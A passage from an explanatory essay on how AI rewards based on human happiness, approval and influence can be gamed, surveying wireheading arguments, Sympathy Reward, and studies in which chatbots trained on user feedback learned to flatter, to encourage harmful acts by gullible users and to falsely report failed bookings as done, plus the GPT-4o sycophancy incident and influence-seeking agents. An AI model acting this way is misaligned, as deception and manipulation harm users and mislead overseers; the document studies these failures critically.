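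Hibbard had meanwhile given up hard-wired recognition. In the new version, summarised in the same discussion (Hibbard, 2006), the machine keeps relearning what happiness looks like, and agreement from the people it currently recognises reinforces what it learns. Yudkowsky thought this left a similar problem, because the machine could now build tiny speakers that chirp their agreement.

Later developments have favoured Hibbard on this part of the dispute. Models trained on huge amounts of human writing and pictures can distinguish a drawing of a smile from a happy person. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, and agrees with those who consider it unintelligent to reduce happiness to a count of smileys. Heylighen still accepts that agents exploit badly specified rewards. A classifier can also be right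 about nearly every ordinary picture but wrong about the few that an optimiser would search out, as with the comforting lie that wins a best-of-1,000 selection.

Yudkowsky had another objection, which applies even if the machine identifies human smiles perfectly. In *Magical Categories*, he expects that a weak machine would then produce smiles by pleasing its programmers, while a powerful one would take hold of your face and "wire it into a permanent smile". Better recognition would not prevent this, because the result is still a human smile.

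In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named this kind of failure "perverse instantiation", where a machine meets the terms of its goal in a way that violates what its programmers intended. In his example, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a grin. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead of smiles, it puts electrodes in people's pleasure centres. As with better sensors for Ruth, each correction only moves the tampering to an earlier step in the chain of causes.

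Bostrom grants that such a machine might understand what the programmers meant, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012) disagreed over the same point in *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*. Hibbard argued that any machine clever enough to threaten humanity would be clever enough to learn human values, and Muehlhauser replied that being able to learn them is no reason to act on them. This distinction matters more now that there is little doubt that modern language models know what people value.

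Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, conceded the main point. The 2001 proposal might lead machines to alter people so that they express more happiness, and Hibbard now counted this as a form of wireheading. The remedy was to change whose judgment counts. Write $u_t(h)$ for the value that Ruth, as she is at time $t$, would put on a life $h$:

$$u_{\text{later}}(h_{\text{later}}) \;\longrightarrow\; u_{\text{now}}(h_{\text{later}})$$

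On the left, the machine can gain by making the later Ruth easy to please. On the right, it has to satisfy Ruth as she is today, so it simulates her, shows the simulation a future in which she sits smiling over her drugged tea, and asks what she thinks of it. This removes the incentive to alter her, provided the simulation is accurate. Hibbard didn't want to freeze people's values, since hardly anyone would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries, so the machine regularly updates its record of what people want. It gains nothing by planning to change Ruth before the next update, but if it has changed her by accident, the update will include her changed values.

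### How Sympathy Reward works

Hibbard appealed to a mother's love and a husband's affection. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes (2025) proposes a mechanism that might underlie such feelings, a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem that produces Sympathy Reward. Nobody has mapped this circuit, but the hypothesis is specific enough to reason with.

Suppose Ruth's sister visits and finds her crying over the letter. Something in the sister's brain registers that she is thinking about a person. Her brain also has a setting for whether that person is a friend or an enemy, and a level of arousal that reflects how much the person matters to her. The circuit combines these with how the person seems to feel. One could write it roughly like this:

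$$r \approx f \cdot m \cdot \hat{h}$$

Here $f$ is $+1$ for a friend and $-1$ for an enemy, $m$ is how important the person seems, and $\hat{h}$ is how good or bad the person seems to feel. Ruth is a friend, she matters and she looks miserable, so her sister feels bad.

Ruth's sister goes on feeling bad on the train home, when Ruth is out of sight. Byrnes compares this to a fear of spiders. If the brain generated fear only when a spider was in view, people would soon learn to deal with spiders by closing their eyes. Byrnes therefore thinks that the brain generalises from seeing to believing before it issues the reward, so that believing a friend is suffering is enough to hurt. The brain then learns to desire whatever idea was active just before the reward, and so Ruth's sister comes to want Ruth to be happy as an end in itself.

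The formula includes Ruth's apparent feelings but not her pension or her wishes, so its value is highest when she seems blissful, however she got there. According to Byrnes, sympathy therefore gives people some motive to put the unhappy into experience machines (imaginary devices that supply whatever experiences a person would enjoy) even when they refuse, to slip antidepressants into a friend's drink, or to rescue someone from a struggle that the person finds meaningful. Byrnes counts the lobotomies of the last century among the results of this motive. People mostly resist such impulses, in Byrnes's view because Approval Reward opposes them and is usually stronger.

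A machine with sympathy and nothing to oppose it wants more pleasure and less displeasure, with no special interest in how that comes about or who feels it. It might therefore put people on heroin drips, as in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. If it were powerful enough, it might even kill everyone and fill the universe with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

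If Turner is right about how rewards work, the machine might instead learn early on to want Ruth's problems solved, and keep wanting that. Byrnes has in mind brain-like machines that never stop learning, in which a desire fades once it fails to predict reward. A lasting mismatch between desires and reward is therefore less likely in them than in a model whose training ends before release. But a desire to solve Ruth's problems could survive, because it would keep predicting reward as long as solving them pleased her.

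### Looking away and guessing wrong

A person can game Sympathy Reward without doing anything to the sufferer. Ruth's sister feels bad because she is thinking about Ruth and believes that Ruth is miserable, so she can feel better by thinking about something else. She might also decide that Ruth is exaggerating, is coping well, brought the trouble on herself or isn't very important. In the formula, these moves raise $\hat{h}$, flip $f$ or shrink $m$. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things, and finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. This may be partly because anxiety draws attention back to whatever is wrong, and partly because people like to think of themselves as compassionate.

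Ruth's original assistant has no reason to look away, since it earns points when she smiles and loses none when she cries. Suppose the company tries to improve it by deducting a point for every hour she looks upset, while an hour when the assistant doesn't see her counts as zero. If the phone call makes her tense for two hours and content for the next four, the assistant earns +2 over the evening. If the pension office keeps her waiting for five hours and she is content for only one, it earns −4, and it would have scored higher by spending the evening in another room, where it couldn't see her. The penalty for distress therefore gives the assistant a reason to avoid Ruth when she most needs help.

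The company could score every unobserved hour as a bad one, but then the assistant would have a reason to follow Ruth everywhere. Hibbard's 2005 design similarly keeps dead people in the total at the lowest possible value, because a machine might otherwise remove an unhappy person's low score by letting that person die.

An agent that makes its own estimates of people's feelings can also become too optimistic, much as Africa and Ting's model did when its own grades became its reward. The same could happen to a learned estimate of Ruth's mood if the assistant's reward training could alter it. Holding the estimator fixed would prevent this, although the assistant could still choose what information the estimator receives.

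Other mistakes involve no self-serving motive. Byrnes notes that sympathetic people often want others to be in situations that they would enjoy themselves, especially if they aren't paying much attention. A sociable nephew might throw Ruth a surprise party when she wanted a quiet evening with her sister. The empathic robot and Hewson's kindness both have this flaw built in, because they use the agent's own rewards to judge what is good for the recipient. Bussmann and colleagues suggest combining their method with techniques that infer what others want from their behaviour, or letting the other agent signal when the agent's guess is badly wrong. That would help with the party, but it would also give Ruth, or anyone who wanted something from the assistant, a reason to fake distress. Byrnes points out that human sympathy already creates this incentive.

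### What happens when people can stimulate their own brains

Bostrom's example of electrodes and Byrnes's example of drips both depend on a machine being able to produce great pleasure directly. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, draw on research that describes pleasure as a gloss that small "hedonic hotspots" in the brain add to otherwise neutral sensations, not a sensation in itself. A machine that maximised human pleasure in this sense could use drugs or surgery to add the gloss to everything people feel, or rebuild their brains so that they enjoy one experience that is easy to supply, such as lying still on the ground.

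Surgeons have implanted electrodes in people's brains since the mid-twentieth century, and a few case reports describe what happened when patients could control the current. The most famous patient is a young man known as B-19, whom Charles Moan and Robert Heath described in 1972. They had implanted the electrodes partly to try to change his sexual orientation, which is one reason the work is now notorious. When they gave him a button, he pressed it as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session, and he protested when they took it away. Moan and Heath reported euphoria, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge later argued that the record is better evidence of a powerful urge to press the button, along with sexual arousal, than of intense pleasure.

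*Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to treat chronic pain. The electrode also produced erotic sensations, and at worst she stimulated herself all day. She neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to keep the device from her, then demanded it back. An observer who counted only her use of the dial would have concluded that she had found what she wanted.

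Some brain stimulation seems to feel very good. In *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins discuss a man who received it for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. At a high setting he said he felt almost too happy, and he agreed to a lower one. The next day he asked his doctor to turn it up a little so he could feel happier for a few weeks, but the doctor refused.

Animal experiments separate wanting from liking more clearly. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, so researchers can measure liking separately from how hard an animal works for food. Berridge and Valenstein (1991) found that stimulating a region of the hypothalamus made rats eat greedily but didn't increase their signs of enjoying the food. In later work, Berridge and Terry Robinson studied rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger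 involved in motivation. These rats would starve next to a full dish, but they still licked their lips when an experimenter put sugar in their mouths.

So wanting and liking can occur separately in rats, and the case of the woman with the dial suggests that they can in people too, though we can't tell how often from a handful of unusual patients. This creates a problem for happiness rewards that the smile counter example doesn't show. Suppose the company decides that smiles are too easy to fake and instead rewards the assistant whenever Ruth asks for more of something. The assistant could then earn a high reward by making her crave her tea, whether or not she enjoyed it.

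### Would the bliss be so bad?

Some philosophers think that a life goes well exactly to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Muehlhauser and Helm mention Torbjörn Tännsjö, who defended a utilitarian version of this view in 1998. A hedonist can argue that if everyone on the drips feels wonderful and continues to feel that way, their lives are going wonderfully, and that other people's horror is a prejudice in favour of the familiar.

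Muehlhauser and Helm argue that if people recoil from a world of maximum pleasure, pleasure can't be the only thing they value. Hibbard made a similar argument in the 2012 dialogue. When Muehlhauser raised the prospect of a universe full of tiny minds in constant bliss, Hibbard replied that no reasonable person would want that future, so a machine with an accurate model of human values would not aim for it either. A hedonist can accept both arguments, because they concern what people value, and people can be wrong about what is good for them.

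Byrnes concedes that a future of enforced bliss would not be the worst possible one, but thinks people who want to go on living ordinary lives should be able to. This view doesn't require hedonism to be false, because people can be mistaken about what would make their lives go best and still be entitled to refuse the bliss.

The hedonist defence also covers fewer cases than it first seems to. It doesn't currently cover the opioid in Ruth's tea, because tolerance, dependence and overdose could easily leave her with less pleasure over her life. Nor does it cover a machine that maximises smiles or cravings, because those aren't pleasure. It also doesn't show that a machine would be helping Ruth if it took her apart to make room for a thousand happier minds. A utilitarian may welcome that exchange, but the reward was meant to benefit Ruth.

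The remaining case is a machine that can measure pleasure correctly and supply it safely for a lifetime. If hedonism is true, withholding this machine would deprive people of a great deal of well-being, most of all those now in misery. But if hedonism is false, people kept on drug drips would lose nearly everything else they cared about, and their contentment would keep them from objecting.

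## Winning approval by deceiving people or changing what they want

A company that can't measure Ruth's pleasure can still ask her about it. Chatbots have a thumbs-up button, shops send satisfaction surveys, and video sites record what people click. A reward based on this feedback seems more respectful than one based on her face, because Ruth can think about her whole situation before she answers. But she can only rate what she knows about, by the standards she has at the time.

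Isaac Asimov's short story "Liar!" (1941) is an early account of a machine that pleases people by deceiving them. Its robot, Herbie, can read minds, and like Asimov's other robots it must not harm people. Herbie treats hurt feelings as harm, so it lies. It tells the psychologist Susan Calvin that the colleague she secretly loves returns her feelings, and it tells the mathematician Peter Bogert that the director has resigned and chosen him as successor. Both are delighted until Bogert confronts the director and Calvin learns that her colleague is about to marry someone else.

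Herbie can sense people's feelings perfectly, unlike the systems in the earlier examples, but it still lies because a lie hurts people less than the truth when it is told. The lies hurt them later, when they compare what Herbie told them.

Suppose the company asks Ruth to rate her assistant out of ten each evening. The assistant can raise its score by flattering her, for instance by telling her she was right to shout at the pension clerk. It can lie to her, saying that her appeal has gone in when the office has rejected the form. Or it can change what she wants, so that she is easier to please. These methods overlap, since flattery is often false and a lot of it may change a person, but some are easier to catch than others. A call to the pension office would expose the lie. There may be no fact to check about whether she was right to shout. And if the assistant has changed what she wants,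 Ruth herself will defend the result.

### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs

Chatbot companies mostly trained their models on the judgments of paid raters before they became interested in their customers' clicks, which are free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what training on user feedback might lead to. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already behaved well in nearly all their tests. They used other language models to play the users, because experimenting on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. The conversations began from about 128,000 invented situations of four kinds.

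| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy talk | Longs to drink, gamble, steal or the like, and rates encouragement highly | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking help | Wants a ticket or a table, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | Say the booking went through, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure about trying something harmful, and enjoys it if they do | Leave out the risks |
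| Political questions | Lets a political opinion show | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each round of training, the chatbot talked to the simulated users for one or two turns, and a model playing the user scored its replies from 1 to 10. The best-scoring sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made the chatbot more likely to write replies like those in the first group and less likely to write replies like those in the second. This method suits thumbs data because it needs only individual examples labeled good or bad, not pairs of answers to the same question. Training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

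Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the method finds new behaviour only through random variation in the chatbot's replies. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit considers selling drugs from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot calls her plan clever and tells her to keep an eye on the inventory so that nobody notices.

Many clients of a real therapy service would prefer an honest answer, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background notes contained hints that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The others rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else good advice.

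It may seem that so small a minority should be outvoted. Let $p$ be the chance that this particular user is gameable, $g$ the rating the chatbot gains by encouraging a gameable user, and $l$ the rating it loses by encouraging anyone else. Encouragement raises the expected rating when

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,l$$

With no information about the user, $p$ is 0.02 and encouragement is rarely worthwhile. But once the notes show that the user is in that 2%, $p$ is close to 1, and the other 98% of users no longer affect the calculation.

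The chatbot can also learn to pick its targets by a cue unrelated to gullibility. In a version where half the users were gameable, Williams and colleagues removed the hints and made gameable users like red and the others like blue. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target gullible ones. When the two groups opened with identical messages and differed only in how they responded, it still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

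### The fixes that Williams and colleagues tried

They first mixed ordinary safety training into every round. This helped little in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data.

They also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried a plain instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. The veto often helped, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from inventing successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. GPT-4o-mini identified that users couldn't see the failed booking and that hiding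 it was deceptive, but it had trouble recognising the gentler tactic. In the therapy setting, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that were left.

Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after training, and they didn't change at all when 2% of users were gameable. Adding safety data improved the scores but didn't fix the therapy behaviour.

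Williams and colleagues also let a trained chatbot write out private reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and often proposed deceiving people for their own benefit. They warn that written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's answer, so this apparent paternalism may not explain the advice. They suspect the chatbot had absorbed the excuses it gave to users.

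The experiment doesn't show how common such behaviour would be with real customers, because its designers decided what the users would reward and made the booking tool fail every time. It shows that chatbots can learn through training to exploit users' weaknesses when they exist. Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, learned to do so too. The experiment also provides little evidence about changing what people want. Williams and colleagues avoided the term "feedback tampering" because their chatbots exploited weaknesses that the users already had.

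### The GPT-4o update

Less than six months later, a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter and agree with its users too much, reached hundreds of millions of real people. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy describes such models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them instead of giving better answers.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

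The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The other changes, which involved memory and fresher data, had each looked like an improvement when tested alone. OpenAI's assessment was early and doesn't isolate the effect of the clicks, so the episode is weaker evidence about thumbs-up training than the simplified account suggests.

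The episode is better evidence about testing. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its usual behaviour tests also gave good results, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI had rewarded the model partly for pleasing users and then checked the result partly by whether users were pleased. Beigi and colleagues could see their code-writing model go wrong because they had kept a complete set of tests out of its reward. OpenAI's closest equivalent to those tests was the expert testers' unease.

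In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the incident, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that people enjoy at first but later regret. It is less clear that it would help if the flattery changes what satisfies them.

### What flattery does to people's judgment

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often chatbots take the user's side and how this affects people. They tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human answers endorsed what the asker had done or planned 39% of the time. The models' average was 48% higher, which seems from the chart labels to mean percentage points. On 6,560 statements about doing something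 harmful, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

These rates leave out every reply that took no clear position. For a typical model, only about 1,400 of the 6,560 replies about harmful actions counted, so the 47% doesn't mean that it endorsed the action in half of all its replies.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes an exchange about someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is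 commendable", and criticised the park. The human endorsement rate on these posts is zero only because Cheng and colleagues chose posts where the forum had ruled against the poster, but they report that the result also holds in other comparisons, including one with paid online raters.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read either a reply that took their side or one that didn't. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

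| Effect of the sycophantic replies | Imagined quarrels | Real conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in being right | 43–62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21–28% lower | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a non-sycophantic reply apologised or admitted some fault, compared with 50% of the rest. These effects did not change when the tone was warmer or colder, or when people were told that the advice came from an AI, although they trusted it less when they believed that.

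Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. So a company that trained its model on these ratings would teach it to give the advice that made people less willing to apologise.

The experiments had no neutral adviser because people tended to take neutral replies as agreement. Part of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite than they would have been with no advice. The "dependence" in the title is a stated wish to return after one session, which is very different from the attachment that users of companion apps can form over months. GPT-4o and Llama 3 are old models, so the endorsement rates describe their generation better than the current one.

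Still, the live experiment shows an effect on real people, which the simulated users couldn't. After a short conversation, people wanted to make amends less than they otherwise would have. Nobody had trained the chatbot to produce that change, which was a side effect of its agreeing with them.

### A model of changing wants

Ordinary reinforcement learning has one reward function, which stays the same whatever the agent does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with a family of reward functions $R_\theta$, one for each state of mind $\theta$ the person could be in. A state of mind includes beliefs, emotions and wants, and the agent's actions can change it. Each $R_\theta$ can score any action at any time, so Ruth today can have a view about how the assistant should treat her after it has changed her.

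An assistant that acts for $H$ steps then needs a rule for which state of mind does the scoring:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \qquad \text{with } \theta = \theta_0,\ \theta_H \text{ or } \theta_t\,?$$

Using $\theta_0$ means judging everything by what the person wanted at the start, using $\theta_H$ means judging it by what they want at the end, and using $\theta_t$ means judging each moment by what they want then.

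In the earlier example, persuading Ruth that money and her sister never mattered scored −5 by what she wanted in spring and +4 by what she wanted after being persuaded. Suppose the assistant could instead spend the summer appealing until she gets her full pension, or accept a smaller pension that the office will pay immediately. Only the persuasion changes what she wants. The scores are invented and measured relative to doing nothing.

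| Plan | Judged by Ruth's present wants | Judged by the wants persuasion would give her | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appeal for the full pension | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Persuade her not to care | −5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Accept the smaller pension | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

If Ruth's present wants count, the assistant should appeal. If the wants she ends up with count, it should persuade her, because she will then score the summer at 4, whereas without persuasion she would score the appeal at 3 and the smaller pension at 2. If both sets of wants count equally, it should take the smaller pension. All three rules use the same facts about Ruth. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" when no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

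### Adding up satisfaction as it happens

One option is for the assistant to make each moment go well as the person judges it at the time. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks already do roughly this, because each click expresses what the user wants at that moment. They test the idea with the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to believe them if his AI system showed him some. Currently, he scores being left alone at 10 per step and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once converted, he would score being shown conspiracy theories at +100 and being left alone at −100, but he would return to normal if the system left him alone.

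Showing him conspiracy theories throughout costs 100 at the first step and earns 100 at each later one. Leaving him alone earns 10 every time. Conversion therefore gives the higher total when

$$-100 + 100(H-1) > 10H, \quad \text{that is, } H > 2.2$$

A system that plans one or two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, but one that plans three or more steps ahead converts him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and the change from one to the other is permanent. If the person's long-run average satisfaction can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

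Whether OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction helps depends on whether people come to resent what the system did to them or to like it. A longer horizon removes some bad incentives. Clickbait, for example, wins clicks now but loses readers' trust later, so only a short-sighted system favours it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to make up the reward it loses at first by converting Bob.

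The argument that converting Bob does him a favour, because the converted Bob gains 100 at every step, assumes that the two Bobs' scores are on the same scale, so that +100 for one outweighs −100 for the other. The model doesn't guarantee this. If the present Bob knew how the sum worked, he could protect himself by reporting −10,000, and a converted Bob could respond by reporting +10,000.

### Why no simple rule settles it

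Hibbard's remedy for wireheading was to judge the later Ruth's life by the present Ruth's values. This protects Bob if he isn't yet a believer. If he already is one, the system should keep him that way under the same rule, and convert him back if he ever drifts away. The rule can also lead a system to change people as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but the life would make him hate poetry. If his original ambition is the standard, the assistant should push him into it and keep him there, however miserable he is.

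Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, including one that allows only plans that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing. In Ruth's table, only the smaller pension passes. For Bob, only leaving him alone passes, which is the right answer in his case. But they give the same numbers as Bob's to Diana, who is lying tired on the couch with her phone. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. The cautious rule rejects the nudges, so it leaves her on the couch.

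Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would want the other system to leave Bob alone. The two cases are mathematically identical, so no rule based only on the scores can produce both outcomes. Someone has to judge that exercise is a better influence than conspiracy theories, or that Diana's consent would make a difference.

In these constructed examples, the system has exact information about how each version of a person would score everything. The examples prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often real systems have the chance to benefit from changing people.

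### How far this applies to social drives

A thumbs-up is like a drive for others' approval in that the reward depends on how another person reacts, and the agent can affect that reaction by means other than serving the person well. The arithmetic about gameable users and about Bob depends only on those two facts. It is still fair to object that a thumbs-up is a training score for a product and has little to do with a built-in social drive. It sits somewhere in the middle of Barto's continuum from extrinsic to intrinsic reward.

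The clearest difference is that a chatbot's training reward normally stops before release, whereas people keep learning from Byrnes's Approval Reward, the human version, all their lives. An assistant with a drive like that could spend years learning what works on Ruth in particular, and would have far more chances to change what she wants than a chatbot that talks to each user for only two turns.

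A lasting drive for approval would also still be there when Ruth found out she had been deceived. A human flatterer who cares what she thinks has a lot to lose if she discovers the truth, whereas a thumbs-up is usually not taken back. So a lasting drive for approval might make an agent more honest than thumbs-up training does, if its lies tend to come out and it hasn't already taught Ruth not to mind them. We can't tell from the experiments by Williams and colleagues which effect would be stronger, because the conversations ended before any customer could get to the airport and discover they had no ticket.

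## Rewards for influence over others

An influence reward depends only on how much the assistant changes what Ruth does, not on what she thinks of the assistant. The assistant earns nothing for flattery or help unless she acts on it. Researchers have mostly tried such rewards in groups of learning agents.

### Measuring influence

The standard version comes from *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018). At each step, agent $k$ receives $\alpha e + \beta c$, where $e$ is its reward from the task, $c$ is its influence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their weights.

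To work out $c$, the agent asks how others would have acted if it had done something else. It predicts how likely agent $j$ is to take each possible action, given what $k$ has just done. Then it repeats the prediction for the other things $k$ might have done and averages the results, weighting each by how likely $k$ was to do it. The average describes how $j$ would behave without taking any notice of $k$. Influence is the gap between the two predictions, added up over all the other agents:

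$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\Big[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a^k} p(a^j \mid \tilde a^k, s^j)\,p(\tilde a^k \mid s^j)\Big]$$

Here $s^j$ is what $j$ can see, $a$ is an action and $\tilde a^k$ is an action that $k$ might have taken. The gap $D_{KL}[p\,\|\,q]$ is the sum of $p \ln(p/q)$ over $j$'s possible actions, and it is zero when the two predictions agree.

Suppose a walker reaches a fork where the safe path is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A guide knows which path is safe and truthfully tells the walker, who always follows the tip. Averaged over the tips the guide might have given, the walker goes left with probability 0.5. After the tip "left", the probability is 1. The guide's influence is therefore $1 \times \ln(1/0.5) = \ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

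Now replace the guide with a guard who tosses a coin and marches the walker down one path by the arm. The probabilities are the same, so the guard also scores 0.69. So does a liar whom the walker believes. The formula has no term for where the paths lead or whether the walker agreed to go. (Jaques and colleagues measure the action an agent chooses, so the guard's grip counts only if we record where the walker went. A threat would count either way.)

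If the walker thinks about each tip and follows only three in four, the guide's influence falls to $0.75 \ln 1.5 + 0.25 \ln 0.5$, or about 0.13, which is less than a fifth of the guard's score. Force therefore earns more reward than advice whenever people use their own judgment.

Jaques and colleagues prove that, on average, the influence reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which one can write as

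$$I(A^k; A^j) = H(A^j) - H(A^j \mid A^k)$$

$H(A^j)$ measures how unpredictable $j$'s actions are, and $H(A^j \mid A^k)$ measures how unpredictable they remain to someone who knows what $k$ did. The reward is highest when the recipient's behaviour varies a lot and the agent determines all of it. A guard who sends everyone left scores zero, because the walker would also have gone left in the counterfactual average. An assistant that locked Ruth's door every night would also earn nothing, but one that locked it on random nights could earn a reward. If Ruth rings her sister every Sunday whatever the assistant does, the assistant can't earn anything from those calls until it disrupts the habit.

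*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) similarly describes the influence reward as a reward for causal effect, whether or not anyone benefits. Empowerment, by contrast, measures the recipient's own effect on the world.

### What influence-seeking agents did

Jaques and colleagues first tried the reward in a small world where one agent was trapped in a box and another could let it out or keep eating apples. An ordinary learner never opened the box. An agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, because the trapped agent's behaviour changed a lot once it was free.

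They then used two harder games, in which five agents each earned a point per apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when there are fewer other apples nearby, so greedy picking ruins the orchard. In both games, each agent can gain by leaving the cleaning or restraint to others. The table gives the group's total score.

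| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary learners | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, using a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

All three influence methods beat the ordinary learners in both games. Each beat the earlier method in one game and lost to it in the other, although the earlier method had the advantage of letting agents see one another's rewards. The scores come from the best settings found in a search.

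In the game Cleanup, one agent gained influence by giving another agent accurate information through its movements. It stood still unless it was going after an apple. The second agent couldn't see that part of the map, but it could tell from the first agent's movement that an apple had appeared, and it changed its plans. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of bees. Nobody had programmed the agents to signal.

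### Why the recipients benefited

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence another "in a non-cooperative way", and that the results may depend on the task and the weight given to influence. Agents in their games could coerce each other with a beam that took 1 point from the agent that fired it and 50 points from any agent it hit.

They argue that influencing others through messages is safer. In the experiment with messages, agents sent symbols that had no direct effect on the game. The influence reward trained only the part of each agent that chose the symbols, while the part that chose its movements learned only from the game's points. Listeners were therefore free to ignore symbols, and had reason to respond only to those that helped them score. In the game Cleanup, the best setting gave the symbol-choosing part no points from the game.

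The agents that others influenced most also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it. The comparison covered 100 different training conditions, and those that suited learning in general could have produced both more influence and more apples.

The argument also depends on the listener being able to learn from its mistakes. Jaques and colleagues note that their agents met repeatedly, so a liar would have lost influence, and that this might not hold for a single meeting. Ruth may learn to ignore bad advice about pensions if it keeps costing her money, but one convincing lie about a deadline could harm her before she learned to distrust the assistant, and she can't ignore a locked door at all. The listeners' points were also set by the game, whereas an assistant that changed what Ruth wanted would change the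 standard by which she judges its advice.

### Rewarding language models for persuasion

One way to make influence safer is to reward it only when it moves people towards the truth. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in a version of the game Among Us. Four crewmates try to finish their tasks while a hidden imposter tries to kill them, and when someone finds a body, the players discuss it and vote on whom to throw out. Before and after each message, the game asked every living crewmate whom it suspected. The reward for the speaker was

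$$r_t = B_t - B_{t'}$$

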